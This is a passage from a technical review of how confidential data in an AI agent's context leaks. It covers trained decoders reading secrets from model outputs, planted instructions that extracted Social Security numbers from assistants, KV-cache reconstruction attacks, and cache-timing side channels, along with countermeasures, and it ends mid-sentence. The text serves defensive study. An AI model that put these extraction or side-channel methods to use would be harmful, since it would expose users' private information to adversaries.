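A buyer's agent rarely has to write lists of random numbers. In the main test by Fairoze and colleagues, open-ended and conversational requests revealed almost nothing about two-digit secrets. The researchers then took 178 requests that real users had sent to a chatbot and hid a single digit in the context. Even after they removed every digit from the answers, their decoders identified the secret digit in 61% of 80 test cases on Opus 4.6. On GPT-5.4, they identified it from the length of the answers alone in 41% of cases.

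A single digit is easy to decode because it has only ten possible values, and the decoders had seen all of them in training. Removing the digits from an answer also doesn't remove every effect of avoiding a particular digit. For example, a model that avoids writing 3 might offer four tips instead of three.

The same researchers tested the kind of personal memories that providers store to tailor a model's answers. They put random subsets of one invented user's 15 memories into the context of Opus 4.6 and gave it routine tasks, such as writing an email to explain a change in productivity. They then used a trained classifier to predict whether a particular memory had been in the context. It flagged 64% of the memories that were there and 32% of those that weren't, an advantage of 0.319. A second model, used only to detect memories repeated in the text, had an advantage of 0.058.

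The comparison favours the classifier because the second model rarely answered yes, wrongly flagging only 2.4% of absent memories. At the same false positive rate, the classifier found 14.0% of the memories that were present, compared with 8.2% for the second model. So memories influence text that never mentions them, but an observer who needs to be confident about a particular memory gains much less than the advantages suggest. The test also covered only one user and measured only whether a memory was present, which is easier to determine than its content.

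Secrets can show more visibly in creative writing. Holtzman and West (2026), in *Can You Keep a Secret?*, gave models a secret word, told them not to mention it or hint at it, and asked for a short story. The word never appeared in any story, but with "lighthouse" as the secret, Opus 4.6 wrote about an old man who climbs a spiral staircase every evening to polish a great lens. A second copy of the model then had to pick which of two stories, written with different secrets, belonged to a given word. Opus 4.6 picked correctly 78% of the time, where chance is 50%.

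Short jokes revealed nothing about the secrets. Opus 4.6 told the same joke about atoms for 11 of the 15 secrets. Like Qwen3-8B's nearly identical lists, this protects a secret because the output hardly changes with it. A negotiator can't rely on this, because it has to adapt its messages to the piano and the other side.

### How avoiding a number reveals it

Fairoze and colleagues propose that the leak comes from the models' tendency to avoid the number they must protect, which they call suppression. For secrets of N digits they define

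suppression = 1 − P(secret) / 10^(−N)

where P(secret) is the share of the model's N-digit numbers that equal the secret. A model that never writes the secret scores 1. One that ignores the secret scores 0 on average, even if it has favourite numbers, because the researchers draw the secrets uniformly. Opus 4.6 scored 0.63 with two-digit secrets, so it wrote the protected number at 37% of the chance rate.

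Across the eight models, those with more suppression also leaked more. The rank correlation was 0.95, where 1 would mean that both measures ranked the models identically. The researchers also placed several other numbers of the same length in the context, and their decoders recovered only the protected one. Opus 4.6 wrote the protected number 2 to 11 times less often than the other numbers, and Gemini 3.1 Pro never wrote it.

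The correlation mostly reflects the gap between models that leak and models that don't. Among the three models that leak most, it falls to 0.50, but three data points are too few for that figure to mean anything. GPT-5.4 suppressed the secret more than Opus 4.6 did (0.69 versus 0.63) but leaked less.

Simple arithmetic also suggests that suppression in this narrow sense can't be the whole explanation. If a model drew every four-digit number except the PIN with equal probability, an observer would have to see about 92,000 numbers before the PIN was one of the last two missing. The adaptive attack on Opus 4.6 used roughly a hundred numbers per digit. Skipping the PIN would also lower the share of numbers starting with its first digit only from 10% to 9.99%. With eight digits the effect would be far smaller, yet the decoders recovered the first digit from Gemini 3.1 Pro every time.

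The secret must therefore change the probabilities of many other numbers, perhaps all those that begin the same way. The suppression score counts only exact matches, so it captures only part of this change, which may be why it fails to rank the leaky models.

Holtzman and West found a clear case of avoidance in stories. When they told Claude Sonnet 4.6 to avoid anything connected with its secret word, it set 10 or 11 of its 15 stories in a lighthouse, including those whose secrets were "violin" and "copper". The one story whose secret was "lighthouse" took place in a hospital waiting room. A reader of all 15 stories could easily pick out that one.

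### Do stricter secrecy instructions help?

If a model leaks a secret by avoiding it, telling the model more forcefully to protect the secret could make the leak worse. The two quantitative experiments on this had opposite results.

| | Fairoze and colleagues | Bhardwaj and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen3-8B |
| Observer | Text only, with a trained decoder | Weights and prompt wording |
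| Secret | Two digits, ten test values | One of four PINs, or none |
| Measure | Share of digits recovered | Share of cases identified |
| Chance | 0.10 | 20% |
| Result with a plain instruction | 0.054 | 79.2% |
| Result with the strictest instruction | 0.643 | 44.0% |

The decoder for Opus 4.6 was trained only on answers written under one default instruction and was never retrained for the others. Its below-chance score of 0.054 under the plain instruction therefore shows only that this decoder failed, and another might have succeeded. But the lack of retraining can't explain the highest score. The decoder recovered 0.433 of the digits under the default instruction and 0.643 under a longer, more emphatic policy that it had never encountered, although the mismatch alone should have lowered the score. The exact figures are shaky because there were only ten test secrets, but GPT-5.4 showed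 a similar rise, from 0.420 to 0.618.

The two teams also gave different kinds of instructions. The emphatic policy from Fairoze and colleagues listed things the model must not do with the value, such as paraphrasing or transforming it. Bhardwaj and colleagues addressed the leak itself. Detection fell from 79.2% to 60.0% when they told Qwen3-8B not to let the password affect the numbers, to 50.4% when they told it to act as if there were no password, and to 44.0% when they warned it of an audit for leaks. Plausibly, more rules about a number draw attention to it, while an instruction to act as if it were absent works against its influence. Neither team tried the other's wordings.

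The two models may also err in opposite directions, Qwen3-8B toward the secret and Opus 4.6 away from it. Qwen3-8B copied the exact PIN into about 2% of its unfiltered lists, whereas ten even numbers drawn at random would include a given PIN at most 0.2% of the time. If stricter instructions push any model toward avoiding the secret, they would bring Qwen3-8B closer to neutral and Opus 4.6 further from it. However, Qwen3-8B still copied the PIN into 2 to 4% of its lists under the stricter instructions, which doesn't fit this explanation.

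Holtzman and West observed both patterns within one experiment. Their table shows how often a reader matched the secret word to the right story. A rate far below 50% also leaks information, because an observer who knows that the model avoids its secret can pick the other story.

| Model | Told not to reveal the word | Told to avoid everything connected with it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 42% | 9% |
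| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78% | 25% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79% | 27% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 78% | 48% |

For GPT-5.4, the stronger instruction made the secret much easier to detect, raising the accuracy of an observer who reverses the guess from 58% to 91%. For DeepSeek V3.2, the same instruction brought the result close to chance. For Opus 4.6, it only reversed the direction of the result, since 25% below chance is nearly as informative as 28% above it.

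The stronger instruction did make readers much less likely to name the secret. Across the study's seven models, readers with up to 20 guesses named the exact word in 45 of 210 stories under the milder instruction and in 2 of 210 under the stronger one. This reduction is little help against a seller who has already narrowed the limit to two possible values.

Open models also differed widely. In *Don't Think of the White Bear*, Mann, Saxena and colleagues (2025) told nine models not to mention a word and then measured its probability. In most of them, the word was more likely right after the instruction than after a long stretch of other text. GPT-OSS-20B showed little of this effect or even the reverse. Gemini 3.1 Pro leaked about equally under all five instructions that Fairoze and colleagues tried, with 65.6% to 71.2% of digits recovered. Confidentiality requires that the secret not affect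 a model's unrelated answers, and an operator can't tell from an instruction's wording whether it will achieve that.

### Adding noise to the digits

Bhardwaj and colleagues also tested a remedy that doesn't depend on instructions. Before Qwen3-8B generated each token, they added random noise to the scores of the 22 tokens it uses to write numbers. They used perplexity on encyclopedia text to measure how much the noise degraded the model's predictions.

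| Noise (standard deviation) | PINs recovered | Perplexity, noise on number tokens | Perplexity, noise on all tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 of 6 | 8.30 | 8.30 |
| 2 | 1 of 6 | 8.80 | 19.3 |
| 4 | 0 of 6 | 10.27 | 252 |

Limiting the noise to numbers clearly does less damage to ordinary text, but it is uncertain whether it protects the PIN. The researchers don't attribute the drop to the noise, because they tested only six PINs and the runs without noise stored the model's weights at a higher precision than the runs with noise. Their observer also scored the lists as if the model had no noise. An observer who accounted for the noise, or collected more lists, might do better.

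Encyclopedia text is also an easy test for noise that scrambles numbers. At the higher setting, a typical draw of noise multiplies or divides a token's odds by about 55, so an intended offer of 750 dollars could easily come out as 350. Unlike this noise, DP-Fusion at least bounds the leak, by capping the secret's influence on each token.

Fairoze and colleagues suggest training models to write a protected number exactly as often as any other number. That might work for PINs, because a developer can list every possible PIN, but nobody can list every fact that a buyer might tell her agent.

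### From a bare PIN to a full brief

In most of these experiments the observer knew the secret's length and the context held little else, whereas a real brief is messier. Fairoze and colleagues moved the two-digit secret from an explicit "secret code" into a file about the user and surrounded it with other numbers. Exact recovery fell from 38% to 3% on Opus 4.6, and from 49% to 1%, the chance rate, on GPT-5.4. It did not fall on Gemini 3.1 Pro (54% before, 60% after). With four digits in the same cluttered file, the decoders recovered 0.3% of secrets from Opus 4.6 and 1.2% from Gemini 3.1 Pro. Both rates are far above the chance rate of 0.01% but far below 82%.

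Clutter offers little protection against an observer who can manipulate the model. The same researchers used planted instructions to extract a complete Social Security number from personal assistants in 52 of 70 trials on Opus 4.6 and 29 of 70 on Gemini 3.1 Pro.

Newer models have since replaced the proprietary ones in these experiments, and we have only hints about whether the successors leak more or less. Fairoze and colleagues followed one open model, OLMo-3-32B-Think, through its training. An observer's uncertainty about a two-digit secret, out of a possible 6.64 bits, was 2.91 bits after basic training and 1.37 bits after all the later stages, so the finished model leaked more. Across the eight proprietary models, those with higher scores in user comparisons wrote less varied digits, which may make leaks easier to read, but this relationship is no longer statistically significant if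 either of two models is left out.

Holtzman and West found no leakage in stories by Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters, but readers matched 84% of stories by the 70-billion version. This doesn't prove that small models are safe, because Qwen3-8B, a model of similar size, leaked to an observer who had its weights. The effect in small models may be too faint to detect from the text alone.

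### Two roles on the same weights

If the buyer's and seller's agents are copies of one open model with separate contexts, anyone on the seller's side who has the weights can score the buyer's messages against every plausible limit. Using the same model matters. In a test by Bhardwaj and colleagues with seven possible cases, Qwen3-8B reached 68.6% accuracy when it scored lists it had written, while Phi-3.5-Mini and OLMo-2-7B were much less accurate on the same lists.

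The advantage comes from having the buyer's model available, whether or not the seller's agent runs on it. A seller whose agent uses a different model can download the buyer's and do the same calculation. But a seller who rents the same proprietary model as the buyer usually can't obtain the probabilities she would need. Her agent doesn't compute them when it reads a message either, because its context contains its own brief and not a series of guesses about the buyer's brief.

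None of these experiments tested whether one role picks up another's secret during a conversation. The closest evidence comes from stories, where models had no consistent advantage in reading their own writing, since any good reader can notice a theme such as lighthouses. Opus 4.6 matched 87% of DeepSeek V3.2's stories to the right word, while DeepSeek V3.2 itself matched 78%. On Sonnet 4.6's stories, Opus 4.6 matched 66% and Sonnet 4.6 matched 70%.

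Giving each role a different model isn't a reliable defence. Fairoze and colleagues trained small Qwen models as decoders, and these learned to infer secrets held by Opus 4.6 from its public answers. A full set of practice answers for two-digit secrets cost about $134 on Opus 4.6, and the adaptive attack on four-digit secrets cost about $5,000. An attacker pays once per model and can then use the decoder against every user of that model.

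A decoder trained on one model also works partly on another. One trained on Gemini 3.1 Pro reduced the uncertainty about Opus 4.6's two-digit secrets from 6.6 to 4.9 bits, while one trained on Opus 4.6 itself reduced it to 4.2 bits. *Context Inference Attacks Without Jailbreaks* reports that a weaker substitute model was enough to infer hidden context using harmless questions, with success rates of up to 80% on models that process images and text.

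In these attacks, the seller's side learns only from text that the buyer's agent writes, so restricting what that agent will write should help. Refusing to produce lists of random numbers for the seller would close the channel that leaked most. However, the agent's offers are also numbers, and these experiments did not test offers.

### The PIN in the hidden states

The secret is much easier to detect in the model's activations than in its answers. Bhardwaj and colleagues trained linear probes, classifiers that compute a weighted sum of activations, to predict each digit of the PIN from the activations at the first token of the reply. They trained the probes on 90 PINs and tested them on 30 others. The best probe identified the first digit in 97.8% of cases on Qwen3-8B and in every case on Phi-3.5-Mini. Average accuracy over all four digits was about 80% on Qwen3-8B. Probes trained on activations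 without a password, or with shuffled labels, stayed near the 10% expected by chance.

Secrecy instructions don't remove this information. Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026), in *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, told three small open models to leave a concept out of their text and excluded every answer that mentioned it anyway. Probes still found the concept in the activations. The signal was usually weaker than when the researchers asked for the concept, but much stronger than when the prompt didn't involve it. It persisted even when the instruction described the concept without naming it.

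A model can carry information that it doesn't use, so a readable digit may not influence the answer. Bhardwaj and colleagues tested for this influence by changing the activations directly. Removing the direction associated with one PIN lowered detection by up to 50 percentage points, and adding such a direction to a model without a password raised it by up to 80. These largest effects occurred in the middle layers. The average effect over all PINs, layers and strengths was close to zero, so the researchers don't consider changing the activations a dependable defence.

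## Experiments on agents that exchange internal states

Secrets are far easier to detect in a model's activations than in its answers. In some systems, agents share these activations by sending each other KV caches instead of messages, which saves time but also gives the receiving agent any secrets the caches contain.

### How agents pass caches instead of text

Agents that run on copies of one model can do this without any training. As Beheshti and Xu explain in *KVMARK* (2026), their caches have the same dimensions, so the receiver can carry on as if it had computed the sender's keys and values itself. Zou, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems*, built a system called LatentMAS on this principle. It works as follows:

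1. The first agent reads its instructions and the question, which fills a KV cache at every layer.
2. It then reasons without words. At each of up to 80 steps, the software takes the last layer's activations, converts them into the format of an input token and feeds them back into the model. Each step adds an entry to the cache.
3. The software copies the whole cache and places it in front of the second agent's cache, layer by layer. When layer 12 of the second agent computes attention, it can use the keys and values from layer 12 of the first.
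4. The second agent reasons in the same way and passes its cache on. Only the last agent writes text.

Zou and colleagues prove that the handoff loses nothing: the receiver's output is the same as if it had taken in the sender's output directly. The cache also covers everything the sender read. In a chain of agents it keeps growing, as *Task-Oriented Key-Layer KV Communication for Efficient Latent Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) sets out for a similar system. The memory that agent i passes on is

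Mᵢ = Mᵢ₋₁ ⊕ (cache of its own input) ⊕ (cache of its own reasoning)

where ⊕ means joining the caches end to end. If the piano buyer's agent sent its cache to a pricing agent, and the pricing agent then sent its own to the seller's agent, the buyer's brief would arrive as part of the package.

Zou and colleagues tested LatentMAS on nine benchmarks in mathematics, science, common sense and programming. On average, it was 2.8% more accurate than the same agents exchanging text when they worked in sequence, and 4.6% more accurate when several specialists reported to a summariser. It was also about four times as fast and used 71 to 84% fewer tokens. The gain in speed is much more convincing than the gain in accuracy. On 30 competition problems, switching from text to LatentMAS raised the accuracy of the sequential Qwen3-8B system from 53.3% to 56.7%, a difference of one problem, and cut its running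 time from 2,808 to 688 seconds.

Models with different weights need a translator. In *Cache-to-Cache*, Fu, Min and colleagues (2025) let two different models read the same question and trained a small network F to add information from the sender's cache to the receiver's. At layer n, the receiver's cache Cₙ becomes

Cₙ + Fₙ(Cₙ, S)

where S is the sender's cache at the matching layer. A trained switch turns this on only for layers where it helps. With a very small receiver, the method was on average 3.1 to 5.4% more accurate than communication through text, and 2.5 times as fast. On one benchmark, the time per question fell from 1,596 to 445 milliseconds, mainly because the sender no longer had to write an 80-token explanation.

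Fu and colleagues suggest that passing caches could also improve privacy, because the models exchange no explicit text. They didn't test this, and their two models read the same input, so there was nothing to keep confidential between them. One of their preliminary experiments gives reason to doubt the suggestion. They gave a model some worked examples followed by a question, then deleted the cache entries for the examples before it answered. The model got 62.3% of questions right, compared with 58.4% without the examples and 63.4% when the entries stayed in place. The entries for the question evidently contained most of what was useful in the examples. A buyer's agent that deleted the entries for its brief and sent the rest would probably leak information from the brief in the same way.

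In most of these tests the agents had no private information. *When Latent Agents Lie* (Brito and Baquero, 2026) came closer to separate roles by giving each of several specialists different evidence, which a coordinator had to combine. The coordinator answered 22 of 65 questions correctly when it received caches and 15 when it received text, a difference with only weak statistical support. In a follow-up on 21 correctly answered questions, removing one essential specialist changed 10 of the answers. The caches had therefore carried evidence that only that specialist held. This is useful within a team, but it would harm a buyer who needs to keep information from a seller.

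Brito and Baquero's design shows how hard it would be to supervise such a channel, though they didn't measure privacy. Each specialist sent a short readable message along with its cache, and a checker read the messages. The caches came to about 279 megabytes per question, and the checker couldn't tell from the messages what the caches contained. A cryptographic signature on each cache exposed all 295 altered ones, but signatures don't stop the receiver from reading the contents.

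### What an observer can reconstruct

In *Shadow in the Cache*, Luo, Shao and colleagues (2025) measured how much of a prompt an observer can recover from the prompt's KV cache. The observer is a provider that runs the model inside protected hardware but stores the caches outside, because they are too large to fit inside. It therefore has the caches and some version of the model's weights. The prompts were 1,000 real chatbot requests. I quote ROUGE-L scores, which measure how many of the prompt's words appear in the reconstruction in the same order, with 1 for a perfect match.

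One attack runs the model's calculation backwards, which requires the exact weights and the first layer's cache. It recovered nearly all of the input from the older Llama 7B, in which every attention head has its own keys and values. Most newer models share keys and values between heads, so the calculation has no unique inverse, and the attack failed on all but one of those tested.

A second attack searches for the text whose cache best matches the one observed. It works on newer models too and needs the cache of only one layer, whichever it is. An improved version also uses knowledge of how much the model's caches normally vary. With the exact weights, it scored between 0.98 and 1.00 on every layer tested of all five models. With other weights, the results depended on how closely the two models were related:

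| Model available to the observer | First layer | Middle layer | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The sender's exact model | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| The base model from which developers fine-tuned the sender's | 0.87 | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| A separately trained model of the same size | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

Each entry is the better result of the two versions of the attack. The last row pairs Llama 7B with Llama 2 7B, which have nearly the same design, although Luo and colleagues describe it as a mismatch of architectures. The attack probably failed there because Meta trained the two models' weights separately.

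An observer with the cache of every layer can also get a model to restate the text. The restatements recovered the gist more than the wording, with an average score of 0.42. The method worked about equally well on the fine-tuned model.

The table's first row applies to a seller's agent that receives a cache through a system like LatentMAS, since both agents have to run on the same model. The seller's agent also has an easier task than Luo and colleagues' observer, because it needs only one number rather than the whole prompt.

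### Disguising the cache

Luo and colleagues' defence, KV-Cloak, multiplies each block of the cache by secret matrices, shuffles the tokens within the block and adds a secret mask. A server that holds the secrets can reverse these steps before using the cache. With KV-Cloak, none of the attacks did better than random text. Llama 3.1 8B scored 66.8% on a general knowledge test both with and without the defence.

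KV-Cloak took 15.4 milliseconds per gigabyte to protect the cache, or 0.45% of the time needed to compute it. Standard encryption took 3,021 milliseconds per gigabyte in the same test. That is slow, since processors with built-in encryption instructions usually encrypt more than a gigabyte per second, so KV-Cloak's real advantage may be much smaller.

Its security is also less certain than standard encryption's. Luo and colleagues estimate that finding the secrets takes on the order of (b²d + bd²) · b! steps, where b is the number of tokens in a block and d is the length of each key. For b = 16, the block size in their accuracy tests, and d = 128, this is about 6 × 10¹⁸ steps. Encryption designers usually aim for around 10³⁸ steps. Blocks of 32 tokens would raise the estimate above 10⁴¹.

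KV-Cloak disguises the cache, which can keep the buyer's brief from a provider or a thief. But the intended receiver has to remove the disguise, however strong it is, so if the seller's agent is the receiver, it gets the original cache.

If random noise were added to the cache, the receiver would have to use the noisy version too. Luo and colleagues tried noise calibrated for differential privacy with ε = 10⁸, which is too large to guarantee any privacy. On Llama 3.2 1B, this cut the reading comprehension score from 0.457 to 0.258, while the improved matching attack still scored 0.97 to 0.99. With more noise (ε = 10⁷), accuracy was close to zero. DP-Fusion can use a far smaller ε because it only has to limit the choice of one token at a time, whereas cache noise has to cover thousands of numbers per token.

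### Training a transformation against an attacker

LCGuard, which Asif and colleagues developed, changes the cache before the sender passes it on and is meant to protect against the receiver as well. They define leakage by how well an adversary can reconstruct the sender's private input s from the caches M that it observes. Two quantities matter:

L_prior = E[−log p(s)] and L_rec = E[−log p(s | M)]

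L_prior is the adversary's average uncertainty before it sees any cache, L_rec is its average uncertainty afterwards, and the leakage is the difference. If a price limit has 256 equally likely values, L_prior is 8 bits. If the cache lets the adversary narrow the limit to four equally likely values, L_rec is 2 bits, so 6 bits have leaked.

LCGuard replaces the keys K with

K′ = K + W₂ σ(W₁ LN(K))

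and treats the values in the same way. LN rescales the numbers, W₁ compresses them to a quarter of their dimensions, σ is a simple nonlinear function, and W₂ expands the result to full size. Training alternates between two steps. First, a decoder learns to reconstruct the private inputs from the transformed caches. Then W₁ and W₂ change so as to reduce L_task − β L_rec, where L_task measures errors on the agents' actual task and β sets the weight of privacy.

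The table gives results for four agents based on Qwen3-4B that worked in sequence on PrivacyLens, a benchmark about sharing personal information appropriately. An attack counted as successful if a judge model found that the reconstruction meant the same as the private input.

| Method | Attacks that succeeded | Task accuracy | Helpfulness (maximum 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unprotected caches | 87.1% | 72.0% | 0.78 |
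| Agents trained to protect privacy in their outputs | 84.5% | 70.0% | 0.61 |
| Random noise on the caches | 33.2% | 42.0% | 0.29 |
| LCGuard | 21.6% | 71.0% | 0.71 |

Training agents to be discreet in what they write barely changed what their caches revealed. LCGuard was far more effective at limiting what the caches revealed, with little loss of accuracy. In a separate speed test, LCGuard was 3.6 times as fast as communication through text, compared with 4.1 times for unprotected caches.

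For both Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B, Asif and colleagues also report that each of the five methods they compared had the same attack success rate and helpfulness score, to three decimals, on two different benchmarks. Separate measurements would hardly ever agree so exactly, so at least some of these numbers are probably errors.

### Does defeating one decoder stop the others?

Asif and colleagues tested LCGuard against three decoders, with a lower β than in the table. From weakest to strongest, the decoders succeeded in 28.5%, 32.0% and 36.5% of cases. The strongest had only four layers, whereas Qwen3-4B has 36. The success rate was still rising with decoder size, so a larger decoder might well recover more.

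This is because one attacker's success gives only a lower bound on the leakage, as in the guessing game described earlier. LCGuard's training reduces what its own opponent can extract, but it doesn't guarantee that the total leakage falls by the same amount.

In the formula for K′, W₂ expands from a quarter of the dimensions, so its output can alter each key in at most a quarter of all independent directions, and the rest of the key reaches the receiver unchanged. Asif and colleagues also apply the transformation only to the last layer. Luo and colleagues' matching attack needs just one layer, so any other layers that the agents share would need protection too. Nobody has reported testing LCGuard against that attack.

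A differential-privacy guarantee would hold against every decoder, but LCGuard can't provide one because it adds no randomness. Each brief always produces the same cache, so no finite ε can bound the difference between the caches for limits of 900 and 800 unless they are identical. If they differ, an observer who knew the rest of the brief and had the model and the transformation could, in principle, tell the two limits apart with certainty. Asif and colleagues acknowledge that LCGuard offers no formal guarantee and that its measured leakage depends on the chosen decoder.

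### Caches converted for another model

Giving the buyer and the seller different models doesn't by itself keep an exchanged cache confidential, even though the matching attack fails between unrelated models. A receiver can use a foreign cache only after a mapper, a translator fitted on text that both models have processed, has converted it into the receiver's own format. Baser, Jain and colleagues (2026) showed in *Latent-in-the-Middle* that anyone who has the receiver's model can read the converted cache, even without the sender's model.

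The experiments used 500 invented records, such as medical forms and bank disputes, each with ten private fields. With the default mapper between two Qwen models, an observer recovered 94.6% of the tokens and every field of every record. With other mappers for Qwen and Ministral models, the observer recovered 94.5 to 100% of the tokens. Mappers for Llama models were less accurate, and the observer recovered 79.4 to 94.1% of the tokens, including names and diagnoses but not most strings of digits. An observer of a Llama mapper might therefore fail to recover a price limit, but only because the mapper had garbled information that the receiving agent was supposed to get.

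Baser and colleagues argue that the leak comes from the conversion itself. In the first layer, a token's key and value depend only on the token and its position, so a mapper that reproduces them accurately also reveals the text. Leaving out the early layers doesn't prevent the leak, because classifiers trained on public text still recovered 51 to 86% of the tokens from deeper layers of the converted Qwen caches.

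### Text is safer for a party with something to hide

Written messages can also leak secrets, but extracting them usually takes much more effort. Working out a four-digit PIN from Claude Opus 4.6's answers took hundreds of numbers, and attacks on a PIN in a cluttered file nearly always failed. By contrast, a single cache can reveal nearly the whole prompt, word for word. Caches almost certainly leak more than messages, but how much more is uncertain because no experiment has compared the two with the same brief and the same observer.

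Text also gives the buyer more ways to protect herself. She can read a message before it goes out, and a method like DP-Fusion can limit how much the secret affects it. Under the label rules described earlier, a cache computed from her brief needs her approval before it leaves, but she would have no practical way to check its contents. LatentMAS has a debugging mode that turns an agent's wordless reasoning into text, but that text doesn't list everything the cache contains.

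Some caches are safe to send. If the buyer's agent writes "I can offer 750" and a fresh copy of the model processes only that sentence, the resulting cache reveals no more than the sentence does. But it also saves the receiver very little work. The larger gains of LatentMAS come from passing on reasoning that the sender did using its whole context, which for the buyer's agent includes the 900.

Agents that all work for the buyer can still exchange caches, using something like KV-Cloak or ordinary encryption to keep outsiders from reading them. The agents should switch to text before sending anything to the seller.

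## Experiments on timing leaks from a shared cache

Two agents may run on the same server even if they exchange only text, or nothing at all. If that server reuses one customer's KV cache for another, the piano seller can tell from a fast reply that somebody recently sent the same opening text.

The widely used open-source serving engine vLLM stores caches in blocks of 16 tokens. It finds each block by a fingerprint computed from the block's tokens and the previous block's fingerprint, so a new request can reuse stored blocks only up to the first difference. In *Where the Savings Go*, Sun and Xiao (2026) found that reuse saved about 68 milliseconds when 1,024 tokens were already in the cache and about 300 milliseconds when 4,096 were, running Llama 3.1 8B on one Nvidia L40S processor.

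The seller could test the buyer's limit by timing replies only if it knew the brief word for word up to the number. Guessing that text is hopeless if the buyer wrote it freely, but many apps insert each client's details into a fixed template, so two briefs with limits of 900 and 850 might differ in only one block.

A bound on an observer's advantage in this yes-or-no test also limits their chance of guessing a secret. Suppose a four-digit PIN fits in one block, and no observer has an advantage above ε in telling whether a given block is in the cache. Sun and Xiao prove that an observer then guesses the PIN correctly with probability at most about 1/10,000 + 2ε. If ε is 0.1, that limit is about 20%.

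The first attacks, PromptPeek, EarlyBird and InputSnatch, appeared in 2024 and 2025 and recovered other users' prompts by testing candidates one at a time. *Selective KV-Cache Sharing to Mitigate Timing Side-Channels in LLM Inference* (Chu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) lists success rates of 95 to 99% for PromptPeek, with 148 to 306 requests per token, and 89% for EarlyBird, with about 113 requests per token.

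### What a busy server hides

These attacks get harder when other customers are using the server. In *CacheSolidarity*, Pennas, Papaioannou and colleagues (2026) found that the time gap between cache hits and misses grows with the length of the shared text and the size of the model, and shrinks on faster processors. At high request rates the gap almost vanished, because requests spent far more time in the queue than the cache saved.

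Abu Bakar (2026), in *Characterizing Contention-Induced Reliability Collapse in KV-Cache Timing Side Channels*, measured the timing gap between cache misses and hits on a vLLM server that real people were using. The gap is given as Cohen's d, the difference between the two average times divided by the spread of the times. It fell from 0.78 to 0.21 when two background programs began sending requests, and four or eight programs made no further detectable difference. With a model split across two machines, d fell from 3.42 to 0.51. Two small trials with another engine, SGLang, were inconclusive.

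More background traffic didn't always give more protection. In a separate experiment without added load, a randomly chosen hit was faster than a randomly chosen miss 65% of the time. The figure fell to 53% when background requests covered about 61% of the measuring time, then rose to 57% when they covered nearly all of it. Irregular traffic seems to disturb the measurement more than steady traffic. Across 120 runs, d correlated more strongly with the variation in the number of simultaneous requests (−0.42) than with the share of time the requests covered (−0.11).

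Abu Bakar also calculates that a majority vote over nine measurements would raise an attacker's success on the quieter server from 70% to 90%. That estimate is too high, because the attacker's first probe puts the text into the cache and makes later probes fast whether or not the victim ever sent it. Abu Bakar doesn't claim that traffic is a defence, and these figures don't show that it is, because they all come from timing the request that hits the cache. An attacker can time other requests instead.

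### Timing the requests behind the hit

In each step, a serving engine processes a batch of tokens up to a fixed budget, which is 2,048 for vLLM on the L40S, and it takes waiting requests in order of arrival. If one request finds 1,024 of its tokens in the cache, every request behind it moves up the queue by 1,024 tokens. Sun and Xiao placed 16 requests behind such a hit on an otherwise idle server, and all 16 finished 68 to 69 milliseconds earlier, so each gained the full saving rather than a share of it.

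Steps can also magnify the small saving from a cache hit. If the next request in the queue exactly fills the remaining room in a step, 16 extra tokens ahead of it would push its end into the following step, which takes about 156 milliseconds. When Sun and Xiao arranged their requests this way, a hit of only 16 tokens made seven of the eight requests behind it finish at least a full step earlier. An attacker gained an advantage of 0.07 from the response time of the request that hit, and 0.987 from the response times of the later requests.

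On a busy server, absolute times reveal little about the cache, so Sun and Xiao counted steps. The attacker sends its own short requests just before and just after the probe. Requests that finish in the same step return together, so the attacker can see where the steps begin and end among its own requests, however long the queue is. The method mainly requires that nobody else's request arrives during a window of well under a tenth of a second.

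They tested this on one vLLM server with a public record of conversation traffic from Microsoft's Azure service. At loads up to half of the server's capacity, a single probe revealed whether a text of 256, 1,024 or 4,096 tokens was in the cache, with an advantage of at least 0.98. For texts of 1,024 tokens, the probe's own response time gave an advantage of between −0.03 and 0.19 at a quarter and half of capacity. The traffic hid the signal in the probe's own response time, which earlier researchers had measured, but not in the timing of the requests behind the probe.

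In these runs, the attacker answered "cached" in 732 of 733 cases where the text was in the cache and in 1 of 782 where it wasn't. That is accurate enough to confirm a good guess, but less useful for searching a long list of candidates. Sun and Xiao calculate that if only one candidate in 1,000 is in the cache, a "cached" answer might be right as little as 14% of the time, allowing for the limited number of trials.

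The results were weaker in some other setups. The table shows the advantage of one probe.

| Setup | Text length in tokens | Quarter of capacity | Half of capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| One server | 1,024 | at least 0.98 | at least 0.98 |
| Two servers, requests go where their text is cached | 1,024 | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| Four servers, requests go where their text is cached | 1,024 | 0.71 | 0.60 |
| Four servers that take turns | 1,024 | 0.02 | 0.11 |
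| One server with a 70-billion-parameter model | 4,096 | 0.98 | 0.44 |

Rotating requests among the four servers reduces the leak by sending most requests to a server that lacks their text, so honest customers lose the benefit of the cache in the same proportion. An attacker who sent one probe to each server recovered an advantage of 0.34 to 0.41. The fall to 0.44 for the large model happened mostly because the server ran out of memory and discarded the victim's text before the probe arrived.

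Sun and Xiao also tested a system that looks up documents before it answers. The attacker knew when the victim asked a question and guessed which of four passages the system had retrieved first. The guess was right 97% of the time on an idle server and 85% of the time on a server at half capacity, compared with 25% by chance. Although the passages were public, knowing which one a person needs can reveal private information. For example, if a buyer's agent retrieves an article about selling a house after a divorce, a seller who detects this learns why the buyer might be in a hurry.

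The price limit in a template is a harder target. A single block was readable on an idle server, so the seller could in principle use a quiet moment to test whether the limit was 900 or 850. Under load, the shortest text Sun and Xiao tested had 256 tokens, and they put their method's theoretical minimum on this hardware at about 34 tokens. They tested only whether a known text was present and didn't try to reconstruct unknown prompts.

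### Delays and noise

A provider could delay the response to a request that hits the cache until the time it would have been ready without the cache. Sun and Xiao evaluated an ideal version of this defence, in which the request itself is indistinguishable from a miss. The later requests still gave an advantage of 0.96 to 0.99 on both vLLM and SGLang, because the server had finished its work early.

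Adding random noise to every response is a weak remedy, because an attacker can average it out. Suppose the attacker has k requests in the step before the probe's and k in the step after it, the hit shifts the second group by a time s, and the noise on each response is normally distributed with standard deviation σ. If the server's own variation is negligible, comparing the two groups' averages gives

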